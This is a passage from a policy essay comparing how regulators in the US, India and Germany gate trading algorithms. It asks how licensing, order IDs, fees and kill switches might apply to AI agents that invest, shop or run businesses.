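FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, tests the people responsible for trading algorithms. A rule approved by the SEC (2016), the federal securities regulator, requires anyone at a brokerage who is mainly responsible for designing an algorithm, or who supervises that work from day to day, to pass the Series 57 exam and register as a securities trader. According to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Peeks Behind the Trading Algorithms Curtain* (2016), the rule exists because people build every algorithm, and those people should be qualified and easy to identify when it does harm. FINRA calls this registration, but it is in effect a licence, because nobody can do the job without passing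 the exam.

Under the rule, a lead developer must register, but a junior programmer on the team usually need not. A new benchmark index counts as a significant change to the algorithm, but a new supplier of price data does not. If a brokerage buys a finished algorithm and doesn't modify it, the outside designer needs no exam, but the person who monitors it at the brokerage does. The brokerage is responsible for whatever the algorithm does.

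Two parts of FINRA's rule are hard to apply to AI agents. Its definition leaves out software that recommends investments but can't send orders. Robinhood's agent can send orders, but how much of the decision is automatic depends on whether the customer has switched confirmation on. The rule also depends on someone at the brokerage designing the strategy. If a customer describes a strategy in plain English and an OpenAI model works out the details, the customer and the model, rather than brokerage employees, have done much of the design. The monitoring duty is easier to apply because the brokerage can always assign an employee to watch the agents. FINRA held a roundtable on AI in September 2026 and in October was still gathering views for its guidance.

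### India's numbered algorithms

The rules that the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) published in February 2025 come closest to a gate for household investing agents because they cover ordinary customers. Companies that offer algorithms through a broker's software connection must first get onto an exchange's approved list. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) evaluates a provider's background, infrastructure and systems before admitting it. The broker is legally the principal and the provider its agent, according to Rediff's *Sebi Allows Retail Investors in Algo Trading*, so a customer has a known firm to complain to.

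From April 1, 2026, every order from an algorithm must carry an ID issued by the exchange, according to Angel One's *SEBI Algo Trading Rules*. If a burst of strange orders arrives, the exchange can see which algorithm sent them and, in principle, block only that algorithm.

The rules are stricter for a "black box", an algorithm whose logic the customer can't see. Its provider must be registered as a research analyst, and the algorithm must be registered again as a new one whenever its logic changes, according to Tradejini's *What SEBI's New Algo Trading Rules Mean For You*. An AI agent built on a large language model would presumably count as a black box, because nobody can fully explain how such a model reaches a decision. Each change of model would then need a new registration, and so might smaller updates by the model's developer, which the provider may not notice.

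According to Tradejini, customers who write their own algorithms need to register them only if they send more than ten orders a second. That threshold protects an exchange's computers from overload, and it would exempt almost every AI agent. Robinhood handled nearly 30 million agent transactions a day across some 150,000 accounts, which is about 200 per account, or one every two minutes of a normal trading day. Together, the accounts averaged nearly 1,300 transactions a second. A limit on each customer's speed is therefore a poor guide to whether thousands of similar agents could move the market together.

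In November 2026 NSE warned brokers against misusing the exemption by passing off ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" clients, a category meant for people who program their own algorithms. These clients get direct access from a fixed internet address but must give up the right to use the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to get a signed undertaking faces a penalty of ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000 (roughly $1,000), according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026).

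The cap is badly designed because a broker reaches it at 20 clients and pays nothing more for the next 2,000. AI also makes the category harder to police. Someone with no programming knowledge can now ask a model to write the algorithm, and it is unclear whether that person counts as its developer. If not, they may be using an unregistered product from a company that doesn't regard itself as a provider of trading algorithms.

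### The gate that American regulators dropped

In December 2015 the CFTC unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), a broader gate than FINRA's. It would have required certain firms that traded through direct electronic access to register, even if they handled no customers' money. It would also have required the trading firm, its broker and the exchange each to check orders. Its most controversial provision would have let CFTC staff inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena.

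The CFTC received 100 comment letters over three rounds, from exchanges, trade associations, public interest groups and others. Many objected to registration, to duplicate checks and to detailed rules that treated every firm alike. They also objected to the source code provision. A trading firm's code may be its most valuable possession, and one leak from a government computer could let rivals copy it. But Behnam points out that several commenters, including Americans for Financial Reform, thought the proposal left firms too much discretion.

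A revised version in November 2016 cut the three levels to two, but it didn't satisfy the critics. In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew the plan by three votes to two. Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the list of required checks would have "frozen in time" what made sense in 2015, although futures trading had since grown by more than half. The CFTC instead proposed three short principles that require exchanges to prevent disruptions, check all electronic orders and report serious incidents.

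Tarbert argued for relying on exchanges because they understand their own systems best and lose business when those systems fail. In autumn 2019, activity in Eurodollar futures increased the data coming from that market tenfold, and the exchange responded by raising its penalties for excessive messages and disconnecting repeat offenders. This gives Tarbert's case some support, since the exchange could act without a federal gate, but Behnam answered that limits set in advance could well have prevented the surge.

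The industry may have influenced the new principles. FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) says they drew on extensive discussions with its members, who include exchanges and trading firms. Behnam complained that the principles were only three sentences long and required nothing new of exchanges. The industry reasonably objected to handing over source code, but the CFTC could have dropped that provision and kept the rest of Reg AT, as another dissenter, Dan Berkovitz, more or less suggested.

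By contrast, traders supported regulation in Germany. Markets Media quotes Spanbroek, speaking for FIA EPTA, an association of European firms that trade with their own money, as saying that "the Germans did a good thing" by regulating such firms. It reported that he also hoped the German rules would help the industry resist a Brussels proposal to make traders leave each order open for a minimum time. This fits the earlier evidence on capture, since firms may welcome a licence they can get if it helps them avoid a restriction on how they trade.

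An authority that licensed AI agents could avoid most of the fight over source code, because reading an agent's code reveals little about how it will behave. Much of that behaviour comes from the model, whose billions of numbers no inspector could interpret. Records of the agent's actions and access to test it would be more useful and would reveal fewer trade secrets.

### What happened to markets and firms

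The best evidence on the German act concerns prices for the same share on different exchanges. Haferkorn (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading and its Role in Fragmented Markets*, compared countries before and after the act and found that the price gap between Frankfurt and a rival exchange, Bats Chi-X Europe, widened for large companies' shares. If a share trades at €50.00 on one exchange and €50.02 on the other, a fast trader can buy on the first and sell on the second until the prices meet. Traders seem to have done less of this after the act.

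This is a drawback that studies of human licensing wouldn't reveal, but it isn't clear that the licence caused it. The act also introduced fees for excessive orders, which may well have mattered more, because a trader who keeps prices in line across two exchanges has to update orders constantly. The comparison also can't show whether the act made a crash less likely, because crashes are so rare that a country could go years without one under either set of rules.

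The number of firms the act drove away is even less certain. Just before a deadline in February 2014, some British firms learned that they might lose their exemption from the German licence because of how Britain had authorised them. Losing it could have affected all their trading on Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, but BaFin did not say how many firms were at risk, according to WatersTechnology's *BaFin Moves Highlight EU HFT Regulatory Discrepancies*. BaFin gave more time to those that applied for full authorisation in Britain.

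Germany later relaxed its rules, which suggests that the barrier for foreigners was real. It exempted some non-EU market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) from having to open a German office or seek an individual exemption. Deutsche Börse's *New German Law to Ease Market Access for Foreign Market Makers* called the old requirement a significant hurdle for many global firms, though Deutsche Börse owns Eurex and earns more when more firms trade there. The law firm Freshfields thinks the exemption doesn't cover high-frequency trading.

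A more recent survey found that 8% of European firms trading their own money had left the region, 12% had decided to leave and 36% were considering it. FF News attributes this to rules on capital and technology suppliers that came years after the German act. Firms have reason to say they might leave, but the results still suggest that duties added after entry can drive away firms that met the entry requirements without difficulty.

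India's rules were due to take effect on August 1, 2025, but SEBI moved the date to October 1 and then let brokers comply in stages until April 2026, according to Business Standard's *Sebi extends retail algo trading rollout, full compliance by April 2026*. SEBI said brokers had to take part in a practice trading session by January 3, and those that missed the milestones could not take on new retail clients for algorithmic trading from January 5. The penalty was sensible because it put pressure on slow brokers without cutting off customers who already had open positions.

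NSE publishes a list of approved providers, but like China's count of approved chatbots, it leaves out those that failed or never applied. The rules may even have increased entry, since they recognise retail trading through these software connections as legitimate (Ahluwalia, Anand and Jain, 2026, in *Fintech 2026*). It is too early to know whether customers lose less money. SEBI earlier found that algorithms generated 96% of the profits of professional firms trading their own money in Indian futures and options, but that doesn't mean a household can buy the same results from an approved provider.

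Some of the most promising measures don't involve a gate. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, found that some high-frequency traders add to short-term volatility, while others stop offering to trade when markets are under stress. The Bundesbank's *High-frequency trading can amplify financial market volatility* discusses two measures that an entry exam would not provide: incentives for the second group to keep trading under stress, and a delay of a fraction of a second on everybody's orders so that slower traders are less likely to withdraw.

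*Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the rules of trading matter at least as much as who may trade. Using differences in how quickly traders received data when the market opened, the study found that faster access led to larger short-term price swings and more frequent wide gaps between buying and selling prices, though prices also became slightly more accurate. Guo and colleagues argue that Chinese rules, such as a ban on selling shares the day you buy them, push fast traders towards accepting other people's offers instead of making their own. The same software might therefore do more or less harm on an exchange with different rules.

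### One door or many

An exchange can control algorithms because it sees every order before it becomes a trade. Each order has a few standard fields, such as the share, the quantity and the price, so a computer can take less than a millisecond to reject one that is too large or too far from the last price. The exchange can also slow down one sender, halt the whole market, and sometimes cancel trades afterwards.

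An investing agent that trades shares through a brokerage reaches the market the same way a trading algorithm does, so most of these controls apply to it directly. The ID on each Indian order could include the underlying model as well as the provider. An exchange could then see when many small brokerages were selling on the instructions of one model. The ID would not help detect an agent that moved its user's savings into a cryptocurrency traded without a central exchange.

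In one afternoon, a household shopping agent might compare prices at 30 shops, email a seller about a used bicycle and pay through two different companies. The payment company is the closest thing to an exchange, and it can enforce a spending limit. But it sees only an amount and a seller's name, so it can't tell whether the bicycle is stolen or what the agent promised in the email. An exchange already checks everyone, so it needs no duty to do so. Tagging a shopping agent's messages, however, would help only if all those sellers looked for the tag, which is why proposals for a register of agents would require counterparties to check.

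Shops could copy the fee for excessive orders more easily. If an agent makes 5,000 price requests for each purchase, and each request costs the shop a hundredth of a cent, the shop could charge whoever runs the agent 50 cents per sale instead of banning the agent. The fee would reduce pointless requests without requiring anyone to judge the agent's quality.

The agent that manages a company operates furthest from an exchange. Mona could hire a worker or order far too many rubber gloves by email, and no computer checked the order against what a café needs. A kill switch would also do less for such a business. Cancelling a trading algorithm's open orders usually ends its obligations, apart from the shares it already holds, but a café whose manager has been switched off still has staff to pay, food that will spoil and customers to serve. Somebody would have to take over, which the FCA's approach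 of authorising the firm behind an agent at least makes possible.
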